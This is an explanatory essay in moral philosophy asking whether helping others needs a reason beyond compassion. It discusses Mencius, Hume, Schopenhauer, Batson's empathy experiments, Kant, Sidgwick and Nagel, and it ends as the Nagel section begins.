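# Does altruism need a reason beyond compassion? Instinct and calculation in ethics

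## What exactly is in dispute?

People help one another, strangers included, and often cannot say why they should. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about whether they need a reason. Some hold that anyone who feels concern for a person in trouble needs no further argument for helping. Others think that a feeling cannot justify anything by itself, so reasoning has to show why anyone ought to help. Because more people need help than any one person can reach, philosophers also disagree about whether helpers should choose by feeling or by comparing how much good each option would do. These are questions in moral philosophy, though psychologists have run experiments that bear on them.

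### Altruism

Altruism means acting to benefit someone else for that person's own sake. The helper need not give anything up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, Richard Kraut describes a man who is too ill to use his theater ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have the seat. His act is purely altruistic even though he loses nothing. Motives can also be mixed. A driver who slows down near playing children because she does not want to hurt them acts altruistically even if she also has the penalty for reckless driving in mind. Not all moral conduct is altruistic, however. Giving a friend a book because she will enjoy it is altruistic, but someone who returns a borrowed book on the agreed day because he promised to is keeping his word rather than acting altruistically.

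Biologists and some social scientists use "altruism" differently from philosophers, so their results can't be applied directly to altruism in the philosopher's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, an organism is altruistic in the biologist's sense if it lowers its own fitness (roughly, the number of its descendants) while raising the fitness of others, even if it has no mind. Parents who look after a child because they want the child to flourish are altruists in the philosopher's sense but usually not in the biologist's, since their care raises their own fitness. In experimental economics, the word can cover any preference for improving other people's welfare at some cost to oneself, even if someone has that preference only because being generous brings them pleasure.

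Psychological egoists deny that altruism in the philosopher's sense exists. If they are right, any reason to help must ultimately appeal to the helper's own interest, which leaves little to dispute. One argument for egoism holds that every desire is like hunger. Just as a hungry person eats to feel satisfied, a person gives a present for the satisfaction of seeing it liked. Kraut replies that many desires do not work this way. Parents, for example, take steps to help their children prosper long after the parents have died and can no longer feel satisfaction. This reply defeats the hunger argument but not every form of egoism, since nobody can rule out that some self-interested motive accompanies each kind act.

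### Compassion, empathy and understanding

Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering, with a desire to relieve that suffering. Emotional empathy is feeling what another person feels, or what one takes them to feel. Both differ from understanding another person's state, as when a doctor infers sadness from a diagnosis of depression. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025) describes empathy as feeling "with" someone and compassion as feeling "for" them, and warns that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of either.

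In practice these states tend to occur together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Empathy*, Karsten Stueber describes a guest at the funeral of a friend's child. The guest may catch the sadness of the people around him, which psychologists call emotional contagion. He may also imagine how the parents feel, and feel sorry for them. And he may be upset at having to attend because he has important business elsewhere. This last state is personal distress, which is a reaction to another person's trouble but is about oneself.

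Still, each can occur without the others. Kraut describes someone who hears crying and helps only to get a good night's sleep. That person is responding to their own distress, which is hardly compassion. *Solicitude*, a study of palliative care, cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's observation that a torturer may be empathetic without being compassionate. Stueber notes that concern for a sufferer may not require any matching feeling, because detached recognition of the person's need might be enough.

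Some laboratory evidence supports the separation. *On the interaction of social affect and cognition* (Preckel, Kanske and Singer, 2017) describes a task in which people watch upsetting or neutral videos, each roughly fifteen seconds long. After each video, they rate their own mood and their compassion for the person in it, then answer a question that requires either inferring what that person thinks or reasoning about facts. Sharing feelings and working out thoughts engaged separable brain networks, and people who were strong at one were not necessarily good at the other. The same review reports that in psychopathy the ability to understand others is intact but the propensity to empathize is reduced. Compassion activates networks associated with reward and affiliation, which differ from those active when people share another's pain. Brain scans cannot settle how to define these words, but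 the findings are a decent reason not to treat evidence about empathy as evidence about compassion.

Older texts use these terms differently. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought "empathy" into English only in 1909, as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" for much the same phenomena, whereas psychologists now mostly reserve "sympathy" for concern.

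### Three things "why help?" can mean

In an example from Kraut, a child needs to get to the hospital, and a stranger can take the child there at a small cost or inconvenience. The stranger happens to find children adorable and enjoy their company, and so willingly goes along. Kraut stipulates that refusing would be wrong. Someone who asks why the stranger should help, or why the stranger did, could mean any of three things.

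One is the motive, or motivating reason, which is the consideration that actually moves a person to act. Here it is something like the prospect of time with a likeable child. *Reasons for Action* (Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) applies the term strictly, to the consideration that an emotion or desire responds to and not to the emotion or desire itself. So a person who helps "just out of compassion" usually does have a motivating reason, namely that somebody is in pain, but may lack an argument that the pain of others ought to matter.

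The question may instead be about what makes helping right. A justifying reason (philosophers often say "normative reason") is a consideration that counts in favor of an act, whether or not the agent thinks of it. The child needs treatment and the stranger can provide transport cheaply, and those facts favor the trip whatever the stranger is thinking. An agent's motives can be entirely different from the reasons that justify acting. Derek Parfit (1997) imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief, without noticing that the canal is frozen. The belief motivates the jump but doesn't justify it, and the ice is an excellent reason not to jump that has no influence on the jumper.

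Even when the reason that motivates an act also justifies it, the agent may not deserve credit. Alvarez and Way discuss a rescuer who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped inside, which is also the fact that justifies running in. But the rescuer cares about that fact only because a rescue will bring praise and a reward. Most people would withhold credit from this rescuer. Philosophers use "moral worth" to mean the credit an agent deserves for a right act, given the motive behind it.

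Another question is whether the helper had to have the justification in mind. Kraut thinks the stranger on the way to the hospital is open to criticism if fondness for children was the only motive, because the wrongness of refusing then played no part. Yet it would be odd to require helpers always to think about what justifies their actions. Captain Sullenberger landed an Airbus that had lost all engine thrust, and everyone aboard survived. The danger to the passengers justified everything he did in those minutes, but according to Alvarez and Way, he said afterwards that he had not been thinking of the lives at stake and suggested that doing so would have been a distraction.

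The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Kraut objects to what the stranger cares about, while Sullenberger was describing what he focused on during an emergency. A pilot can care deeply about his passengers while thinking only of the controls. Whether compassion is "enough" therefore depends on what it is needed for. A person could consistently believe that compassion is a perfectly good motive and that nobody needs to rehearse a justification before helping, while also believing that a justification exists and that philosophers should try to find it.

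### Two disputes under one name

The debate over instinct and calculation combines two disputes, one about what justifies helping others and one about how to decide whom to help. On an instinct-based view of ethics, compassion or moral intuition (a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning) can properly guide help without further argument. A calculation-based view holds that we should guide help by comparing how much good each option does.

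The dispute about justification is between sentimentalists and rationalists. Sentimentalists hold that morality rests on feelings such as compassion, a view Arthur Schopenhauer defended in an especially pure form. Rationalists, whose modern defenders include Thomas Nagel, hold that moral requirements, including the requirement to help, rest on reason. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Utilitarianism, the best known of its many versions, measures outcomes by total well-being.

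Rationalists in ethics need not calculate as utilitarians do. Kraut groups Immanuel Kant with the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick because all of them have the moral thinker set aside emotional bias toward self and friends, but they need not agree on whom to save. In one of Kraut's examples, a lifeguard can swim north to a group that includes a friend, or south to a much larger group of strangers. Standard consequentialists require impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. They also accept aggregation, the adding up of benefits or harms to different people. For them, the friendship adds nothing to the value of the friend's life, and the lifeguard must go by the balance of good over bad. Someone who also appeals to reason, but demands only that the same rules bind everybody, might accept a rule that lets any lifeguard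 put a friend first.

### Standards and decision procedures

Someone can believe in calculation and still recommend instinct if they distinguish a standard for what makes an act right from a decision procedure, which is the way an agent should think when choosing. Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act for every person. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions.

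Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, illustrates the point with golf. The laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but golfers do not compute forces while planning a shot. Similarly, total return is the standard for judging investments, but buying an index fund may be a better way to choose them than trying to estimate the return on every stock. Among the founders of utilitarianism, Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out his calculus of pleasures and pains before "every moral judgment," and Sidgwick held that the end which sets the standard need not be the end at which people consciously aim. The work of the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare can support a stronger claim, that most people usually ought to follow their moral intuitions because these evolved to produce good results in the circumstances people are likely to meet.

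A utilitarian can therefore say that the trip to the hospital is right because of its outcome, and that the stranger who goes on impulse has decided in the best way available. Some opponents call this view self-refuting, and others say that a standard loses its force if people ignore it in real decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong considers the view coherent, since a standard can still help people choose among decision procedures and improve them with experience. That seems right, but the case for instinct then depends on its results. If compassion or intuition regularly leads people to send help to the wrong place, a utilitarian has to stop recommending it in those cases.

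Compassion can also move someone to help even when their method is much less emotional. In another of Kraut's examples, a nurse in a war zone has good reason to feel compassion for the wounded, but she may save more of them if she trains herself to feel little while she works. A donor moved by compassion may compare charities by their results before choosing one, as do effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to find where help does the most good.

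Kraut thinks it is easy to defend a man who gives to cancer research because his mother died of cancer, even if the money would do more good elsewhere, as long as we don't assume that utilitarianism is true. He then imagines someone who hears a child in the water cry for help while on the way to an essential meeting of a group that prevents drownings. If this person misses the meeting, the group will suspend its work for months and many people will drown. Kraut grants that it would be "cold and calculating" to walk past, but he finds it plausible that sentiment should guide whom we help when it expresses a long and meaningful bond, and should not when it is a brief reaction to a stranger's cries.

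## Can compassion be the whole basis of helping others?

### The child at the well

In the fourth century BCE, the Confucian philosopher Mencius asked people to imagine suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel alarm and compassion, he said, and not because they wanted to get on good terms with the child's parents, wanted to win a good reputation among neighbors and friends, or disliked the sound of the child's cries. He inferred that "if one is without the feeling of compassion, one is not human" (the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mencius*).

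Mencius was arguing partly against Yang Zhu, who seems to have held that nothing is more natural to human beings than looking after themselves. In Mencius's example, an onlooker who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well reacts spontaneously, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) stresses, and so has no time to work out what they might gain from a rescue. But Mencius claims only that anyone would feel something, not that everyone would try to save the child.

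Mencius's inference about being human looks too strong, since some people feel very little for others. The sinologist A. C. Graham argued that Mencius's contemporaries used "human nature" to mean the traits that humans develop in an environment that is healthy for them. Similarly, it is in the nature of an orange tree to bear fruit, although most orange seeds never germinate. If Mencius used the term in the same way, a few pitiless people don't refute his claim, but the claim also becomes harder to test.

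Mencius called compassion a "sprout" and did not think it was enough by itself. In one dialogue, a king has spared an ox on its way to slaughter because it looked frightened, like an innocent person going to execution, yet he goes on waging wars and overtaxing his subjects. Mencius urges him to extend to his people what he felt for the ox. To do so, the king would have to notice that their suffering is like the animal's in the way that matters, come to feel for them too, and then change his policies. The philosopher David Nivison asked why noticing a similarity between an ox and a peasant should give the king any motive to help the peasant.

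### Hume on where reasons stop

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reasoning moves people to act, including to help others, only if they already care about something. Reasoning traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but neither is a motive by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. He uses the sum to work out how much to pay, but it would not move him to pay if he did not care about paying. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

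Hume later added an argument about justification. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he may say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no answer and doesn't need one. Hume thought something must be desirable on its own account, or the questions would go on forever. Psychologists who study altruism reason in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of empirical work on altruism, a desire is instrumental if someone has it because satisfying it should lead to something else they want. Some desires must be "ultimate," or held for their own sake, to avoid a circle or an infinite regress.

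If the desire that another person not suffer can be an end in itself, then a rescuer who says "the child would have drowned" has given a complete reason for helping. The rescuer would need no further reason, just as no one needs a reason to hate pain.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks every motive needs an argument behind it, but it shows only that the questions stop somewhere, not where. An egoist can accept every step and say the questions always stop at the agent's own pleasure. They can also stop at another person's harm. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that revenge breeds a desire to hurt someone that serves neither that person's good nor the avenger's interest. So a desire can be ultimate without being good. A defender of compassion has to say what sets it apart from spite, as Arthur Schopenhauer tried to do.

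### Schopenhauer's proof

In 1837 the Danish Royal Society of Sciences set a prize question about the foundation of morality. Schopenhauer submitted the only entry, *The Basis of Morality* (1840, English translation 1903), but the Society refused him the prize. He wanted to describe morally good conduct and trace it to its source, and did not think ethics should tell people what they ought to do.

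He therefore had to assume that such conduct exists. He admitted that experience cannot settle this, because we can observe only the act, never the motive. But he thought few people seriously doubt it, and he cited Arnold von Winkelried, who asked his comrades to look after his wife and child and then gathered as many enemy spears as he could into his arms. He addressed his argument only to readers who saw no selfish purpose in that act.

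The proof has nine premises. In them, "weal and woe" means well-being and suffering in the widest sense, that is, whatever suits or thwarts a will.

1. Every action needs a sufficient motive, just as a stone needs a push before it moves.
2. Given the agent's character and a sufficient motive, the action follows unless a stronger motive prevents it.
3. Only weal and woe can move the will, so every motive has to do with them.
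4. Every action therefore has as its ultimate object some being that can fare well or badly.
5. That being is either the agent or someone else whom the action affects.
6. An action is egoistic if its ultimate object is the agent's own weal or woe.
7. The same holds for leaving something undone.
8. Egoism and moral worth exclude each other.
9. Nobody has duties to themselves, so conduct has moral significance only through its effect on others.

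An act with moral worth must therefore be ultimately motivated by someone else's well-being or suffering. Schopenhauer defines egoism very broadly. It includes hoping for heaven, protecting one's reputation, upholding a rule of mutual aid because one may need help some day, acting to preserve one's sense of dignity, and working to perfect oneself. It also includes obeying an absolute command, since he thought that only fear of the consequences could make anyone do so.

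Schopenhauer at first left malice out to keep his argument simple. His full version has three basic motives, which can work singly or in pairs. Egoism is the desire for one's own well-being, malice is the desire for another's suffering, and compassion is the desire for another's well-being. He argues that acts with moral worth exist and that neither egoism nor malice can produce them, so they must come from compassion.

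Schopenhauer then asked how another person's pain can move me as directly as my own. He answered that I must to some extent identify with the sufferer, so that the difference between us partly disappears. He called this the great mystery of ethics and thought only metaphysics could explain it, but he also thought it happens every day, whenever someone helps a stranger on impulse. Compassion in its weaker form keeps people from doing harm, which is the root of justice, and in its stronger form moves them to help. This "suffering with" another "rests on no arguments and requires none." If someone asked what he would get out of giving to a poor man, Schopenhauer would reply that he would get nothing except that the man's lot would be that much lighter, and that anyone who finds this insufficient wanted to buy something rather than give.

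"Requires none" need not mean that no one argues. One of Schopenhauer's own examples of compassion on a large scale is Britain's payment of twenty million pounds to free the slaves in its colonies, which he says followed long consideration and many stormy debates.

### Caius and Titus

Schopenhauer supported the proof with what he called a crucial test. Two young men, Caius and Titus, each love a woman who prefers someone else. Each decides to murder his rival, certain that nobody will ever suspect him, but draws back while preparing to do it. Schopenhauer lets the reader choose Caius's reason. Caius may have feared God's judgment, or reasoned, with Kant, that his principle could not serve as a law for all rational beings and that he would be treating his rival merely as a means. He may have found, with Francis Hutcheson, that his moral sense forbade the murder, or foreseen, with Adam Smith,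 that no spectator would sympathize with him. Titus says that making the arrangements forced him to think about his rival instead of his own passion, and that he saw for the first time what was going to happen to the man. Pity overcame him and he could not strike. Schopenhauer asks which is the better man, and to which the reader would rather entrust their own fate.

Most readers will probably choose Titus. But the comparison is lopsided, because Caius always talks about a theory. He never says that his rival wants to live as much as he does, though a follower of Kant could think this, and it would at least be a thought about the victim. Caius sounds just as odd when he borrows from Hutcheson and Smith, who both based morality on feeling. Apparently people are put off because he is thinking about his principles and not about the man he was about to kill. This supports a claim about motives,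 that it is better to be moved by the person than by a doctrine about persons. It leaves open whether anything besides the pity Titus happened to feel justifies sparing the rival.

The second question is also harder than Schopenhauer allows. Titus had already decided to commit murder and stopped only because the preparations made him picture his victim. Someone choosing whom to trust with their life might reasonably prefer a person who would stop without having to picture the victim.

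### Do compassionate helpers only relieve themselves?

Psychological egoists reject the assumption the proof depends on. They can agree that Titus felt pity and that the onlooker pulls the child back from the well, but argue that each acted to end his own unpleasant feeling. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson represents this view with La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain." Heroism does not clearly refute egoism. *Altruism: Myth or Reality?*, an article in the magazine *In-Mind*, points out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the guilt he expects to feel if his comrades die, or may be hoping for admiration or a reward in the afterlife. He may also have misjudged the danger.

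Batson set out to test his "empathy-altruism hypothesis", which holds that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. By "empathy" he means feeling sympathetic, tender and compassionate toward someone in need, so his hypothesis is about compassion, not about sharing another's pain. He saw that walking away can end people's own discomfort but not the victim's suffering. So when it is easy to walk away, the egoist's explanation, that people help to relieve their own discomfort, predicts less helping than his does.

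In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, "Elaine," attempt a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students believed they were watching her live over closed-circuit television, but Elaine was an accomplice and the film was a recording. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant suggested that the observer might be willing to take her place, and the experimenter then asked each student whether she would.

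The researchers told some students that refusing meant they could leave, and others that it meant watching eight more trials. They also showed each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, her answers closely matched their own, which was meant to raise their empathy. For the rest, her answers were very different. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

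| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as an egoist would predict. Those with more empathy stayed and helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only eleven students, so the gap between 91 and 82 percent amounts to one person. But Batson's group ran six such experiments, using two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need, and the pattern held in all but one. In that one, the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful," and even students who reported considerable empathy tended to leave if they could. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, which allows other desires to outweigh compassion, but it shows that compassion can fail to make people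 help when helping requires a greater sacrifice.

Mencius considered this form of egoism when he denied that the onlooker acts merely out of dislike for the child's cries. But an egoist can reply that someone who gets away from a cry may still remember it. Perhaps the students who felt for Elaine helped because they expected the memory of her to trouble them if they didn't. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. People who felt more empathy were more likely to help, even when they expected to forget easily.

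Mencius also denied that the onlooker is after a good reputation. Fultz and colleagues (1986) gave students notes from "Janet Arnold," a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend, and offered them the chance to spend time with her. In one condition, the notes and the reply were in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn about the offer. In the other, both she and the experimenter would know if the student refused. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to read objectively, whether or not anyone would find out.

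A subtler egoist explanation is that people help because they want to share in the victim's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this idea. In one, only some participants expected to hear afterwards how the person they helped was doing. None of the three supported the egoist explanation.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) raised a different challenge. They measured "oneness" by asking people to choose among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent themselves and the person in need, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. They concluded that oneness, not empathy, leads people to help. If helpers really lose track of where they end and the other begins, the distinction between altruism and egoism no longer holds. Batson's group repeated the work with what they considered better methods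 and found that empathy did matter. The measure also doesn't show that helpers see themselves and the other as one person. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself because she will be that old woman, but someone who picks overlapping circles may feel close or similar to another person without believing that they are literally the same person, which would be a delusion.

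Schopenhauer is more vulnerable to this challenge than Batson, because he explained compassion by saying that the difference between self and other partly disappears. If it disappeared completely, helping would be egoism by his own definition. He seems to have seen this danger, and he criticized an earlier writer, Cassina, for claiming that compassionate people imagine themselves in the sufferer's place and feel the pain as their own. Schopenhauer insisted that we remain convinced that the other person is the one suffering, and that we feel the distress in that person, not in ourselves. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the difference disappears, though it leaves less for his metaphysics to explain.

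Egoism could still explain why people help even when sealed envelopes hide their choices from other people, because many believe that a supernatural being sees what they do and may punish them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, nobody has systematically tested this explanation. The early experiments also had small samples, but a preregistered online study of 680 participants by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) clearly confirmed that empathy and helping are associated. It is less informative about why. Work with toddlers provides a little evidence on that question. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about eighteen months will cross a room, unasked and unrewarded, to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Children that young are unlikely to be managing their reputations, although adults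 may have rewarded them for helping in the past.

The most popular egoist explanations have generally done badly in experiments designed to test them fairly. Schopenhauer's assumption that people sometimes help for another's sake is reasonable, though unproven.

### The motive Schopenhauer left out

His proof also requires that there be no fourth motive. This part is weaker, because people seem to want some things that are good for nobody in particular, such as the preservation of great works of art. More importantly, they seem to want to do their duty. Batson uses the word "principlism" for motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle such as fairness. Suppose a person visits a disagreeable relative in the hospital because she thinks it would be wrong not to. She may feel no compassion, and she doesn't appear to want anything for herself.

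Schopenhauer held that only weal and woe, meaning well-being and suffering, can move the will. This premise rules out helping someone purely from respect for duty, so any act that seems dutiful must really come from fear, self-interest or unrecognized compassion. His narrow definition of "duty" makes this consequence easier to miss. For him, a duty is an act whose mere omission wrongs somebody, and it depends on an agreement, except in the case of parents and people who owe reparation. By this definition, a lawyer has duties to a client, but nobody has a duty to help a stranger. He suggested that people who think they act on Kant's principle either behave like pedants or misread their own nobler motives.

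Some of them may, but this is a guess about people's motives, which Schopenhauer himself conceded cannot be observed. Later research has not confirmed it. Batson knew of no clear evidence for or against the idea that moral principles serve as ultimate goals. Other researchers argue that people have ultimate desires to comply with the norms of their culture, or that some helping comes from habit or evolved reflex and involves no ultimate desire. Until someone rules out these possibilities, the elimination argument is incomplete and shows at most that compassion is one morally good motive.

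The premise that egoism and moral worth exclude each other has a smaller problem. A chapter earlier, Schopenhauer says only that a selfish motive lowers the value of an act when it accompanies other motives, and destroys that value when it is the only one. This milder view is more plausible, since most kind acts have mixed motives, but it does not support a premise that denies moral worth to any act with a selfish aim, however remote.

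### Why compassion needs principles

Schopenhauer wrote that compassion often comes too late, so "noble minds" learn once and for all how much pain injustice causes and adopt the rule of harming nobody, rather than waiting to be moved each time. In his view, principles are not the source of morality, but a moral life is impossible without them. He compared them to a reservoir that stores water from a spring that does not always flow. Without principles, people would give in to greed and anger whenever something provoked them. When a principle weakens, compassion can renew it. A man tempted to keep a valuable object he has found will most easily decide to return it if he pictures the owner's distress, which is why notices about lost money so often mention that the owner is poor or a servant.

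This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because on most days the just person acts on a principle while feeling nothing in particular. Schopenhauer says that compassion is then working "potentially," but the person may find this hard to tell apart from the sense of duty that Schopenhauer left out of his account. The principle also covers wrongs that don't arouse compassion. Schopenhauer observed that people are less troubled by cheating the state treasury than by cheating a poor man, for this reason. Such fraud is still wrong, and he had to explain this by the rule of respecting every right. Richard Kraut argues similarly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it would be absurd to refrain from torturing someone only if the idea happened to upset us, and that people have to reason their way to a general policy.

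Compassion is a more plausible source of helping than of not harming, but it does not account for all helping either. Schopenhauer held that only another's suffering arouses direct sympathy, and that a person's contentment in itself leaves us indifferent. Kraut's altruists also include someone who founds a school so that children will enjoy being good at music or sport, and those children need not be suffering. If Schopenhauer is right about what compassion responds to, a founder who acts for their sake has some other motive, perhaps simple goodwill, and it would be strange to deny that this motive has any moral worth.

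### Compassion as the fitting response

More recent philosophers have defended feeling in ethics without relying on Schopenhauer's list of motives. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings starts from natural caring, as when a mother who must get up for her crying baby also wants to. She thinks that the moral point of view grows out of this attitude and that nothing more basic justifies adopting it. When the feeling fails, the carer draws on memories of caring and being cared for, and on an ideal of herself as a caring person. These serve roughly the same purpose as Schopenhauer's reservoir, but they are not rules. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Michael Slote turns the approach into a test of right and wrong. He holds that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others.

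Kraut gives the general argument for such views. Other accounts of altruism justify helping by the helper's own flourishing, by the total amount of good, or by a rule that everyone can accept. To a sentimentalist, all three seem "too cold and calculating." On this view, a particular person's suffering warrants compassion, just as the death of someone we love warrants grief. Grief cannot bring anyone back, so its point does not depend on its results. Helping is the proper way to act on compassion. If someone sees suffering, feels nothing and does nothing, the main fault is indifference, and the failure to act is a secondary fault that follows from it.

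This is a better position than Schopenhauer's because it explains what is right about compassion, beyond the observation that people feel it. It can also distinguish compassion from spite, since another person's pain does not merit delight. But it does so by bringing in a reason, because to call a response fitting is to say that something about the situation counts in favor of it, which is what a justifying reason does. Kraut himself writes that even his war-zone nurse "has reason to feel compassion," though stronger reasons override it. Sentimentalists of this kind can therefore say that a helper needs no reason beyond the other person's suffering, but not that helping needs no reason at all.

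Most sentimentalists want to say that any sufferer merits some compassion from anyone, but the comparison with grief doesn't explain why. Grief is fitting for people who have lost someone they loved, and nobody expects it of everyone who reads the death notices. If compassion were like that, strangers would have no complaint against those who felt nothing for them. Mencius's king raises the same problem. He felt for the ox and ignored his subjects, but he could not learn from that feeling alone that his compassion was out of proportion. He would have to compare the two cases. Fittingness also doesn't settle how much help to give, or to whom, when compassion is stronger for people who are close by or easy to picture.

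Kraut accepts part of the sentimentalist case. He agrees that feelings can be fitting whatever they lead to, since parents should care what happens to their children even when they can do nothing about it. He also doubts that philosophers must find some further defect in people who care about nobody. Such people may be irrational, or worse off for their indifference, but their only failing may be that they ought to have cared about someone and did not. Telling them so will not move them if they do not already care, and if Hume was right about reason, no argument could, though rationalists think that at least one can.

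## Does reason require us to help, even without compassion?

### The amoralist

Rationalists need an argument that holds even for someone who doesn't care about other people. Bernard Williams described such a person in *The amoralist*, a chapter of his 1972 book. The amoralist understands moral requirements but is indifferent to them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams wrote that refuting the amoralist would take an "Archimedean point", a commitment that even he holds and that, properly thought through, would show he is irrational or at least mistaken.

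Being an amoralist is harder than it sounds. According to Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of course notes on Williams, the amoralist can't resent people who treat him badly, because resentment involves a view about how people may treat one another. He also can't think of himself as an especially fine person, or help others because they need it. Someone who never helped for that reason would be a psychopath, but a more ordinary amoralist might look after his mother because she is sick and needs him. He already treats a person's need as a reason to help, though only if he happens to care about the person. Williams saw a kind of inconsistency in this, but he thought that such a man needs more imagination and wider sympathies, and that an argument would not persuade him.

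The amoralist can also answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that he helps this woman because she is *his* mother, so a stranger's need is a different matter. To refute him, a rationalist would have to show that he can't pick and choose in this way.

### Kant on a world where nobody helps

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, usually called the *Groundwork*), Kant imagines a prosperous man who sees others struggling. The man wishes them no harm and will take nothing from them, but he doesn't want to contribute to their welfare. Kant tests this principle by asking whether the man could will that everyone act on it, as if by a law of nature.

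Some principles fail this test because we cannot conceive of a world in which everyone followed them. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and there would be no point in making a false one. A world in which nobody helps is conceivable, and Kant admits that humanity could survive in it. But he thinks the man cannot will such a world without his will contradicting itself, because the man may at some point need other people's love and sympathy, and his own law would then deprive him of all hope of the help he wants.

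The resulting duty is fairly loose. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that Kant's duties of love are first of all duties to have certain ends. The man must care about other people's happiness as a goal, but Kant doesn't require him to help on every occasion.

Schopenhauer thought this argument was egoism in disguise. In his view, what a person can will as a law for everyone depends on his own advantage. Since he must imagine himself sometimes needing help, he chooses kindness, hoping to receive it rather than to practice it. Schopenhauer compared him to a miser who hears a fine sermon on charity and is tempted to go begging. He also quoted a later passage in which Kant says that if a man announced his unwillingness to help others, everyone would be justified in refusing to help him. To Schopenhauer, this was a bargain for mutual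 benefit, which might do as the foundation of a state but not of ethics. He added that someone who trusted in his own strength, and never pictured himself needing help, could happily will that everyone be hard-hearted.

Sidgwick made a similar objection in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). A strong man might weigh the chances of life and decide that he and others like him would lose more by helping than they would gain from being helped. Sidgwick also thought that some people are so independent that they would rather endure any hardship than accept aid.

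These objections succeed if Kant was recommending kindness as a form of insurance. Barbara Herman argued in 1984 that he was not, since the duty to help would then vary with each person's willingness to take risks. According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)*, a 2012 commentary, her reading starts from the fact that people pursue their ends by using their own powers, objects, and the services of others. Rational agents have some ends that they cannot give up, which Herman identifies with what Kant called "true needs", and no human being can be sure of meeting these alone. So no human being can rationally will a world without help, however unlikely they are to need it. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to renounce in advance every end that might require someone else's help. Herman calls a person who does this a "negative Stoic". He would have to value independence above everything else,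 whatever happened to him, and he might need other people's help to resist the temptation to give it up.

Herman's argument is better than the one Schopenhauer attacked, though according to the commentary it may still rest on prudence, because it starts from what the agent needs. A Kantian can answer that the man's needs show he is making an exception for himself, by relying on other people's readiness to help while refusing to help them. On this view, his needs are not supposed to be his motive for helping. The duty Herman defends is still narrow. She accepts that rational beings who could manage entirely alone would not have it. It also covers only true needs, so many acts of kindness are not duties.

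The amoralist can reject the argument at an earlier point, because he never proposed that everyone should act as he does. He wants to keep refusing help while others keep giving it, and he can will that without contradiction. Kant believed that every rational agent is committed to principles that could hold for all, but he needs a separate argument for this, since he assumes it in the example of the man who won't help.

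### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

Sidgwick argued from a few moral principles that he thought were self-evident to anyone who considers them carefully, not from anybody's needs. One is that a person should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner. Another is that, from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He concluded that a rational being should aim at good in general, not merely at part of it.

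This argument can persuade an egoist who says he pursues his own happiness because it is good from the point of view of the universe, since he has to admit that other people's happiness is equally good from there. But an egoist may say only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, without claiming that it is good from that point of view. Sidgwick conceded that he could not argue such an egoist out of his position, because he could not show that it is irrational to treat the difference between oneself and others as fundamental. He ended the book without reconciling self-interest and benevolence, which both seemed reasonable to him.

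### Nagel's argument from the reality of other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel (1970) argued that altruism is one of the basic rational requirements on desire and action. By "altruism" he meant that another person's interest directly gives us a reason to act, even if we feel no affection or sympathy for them.

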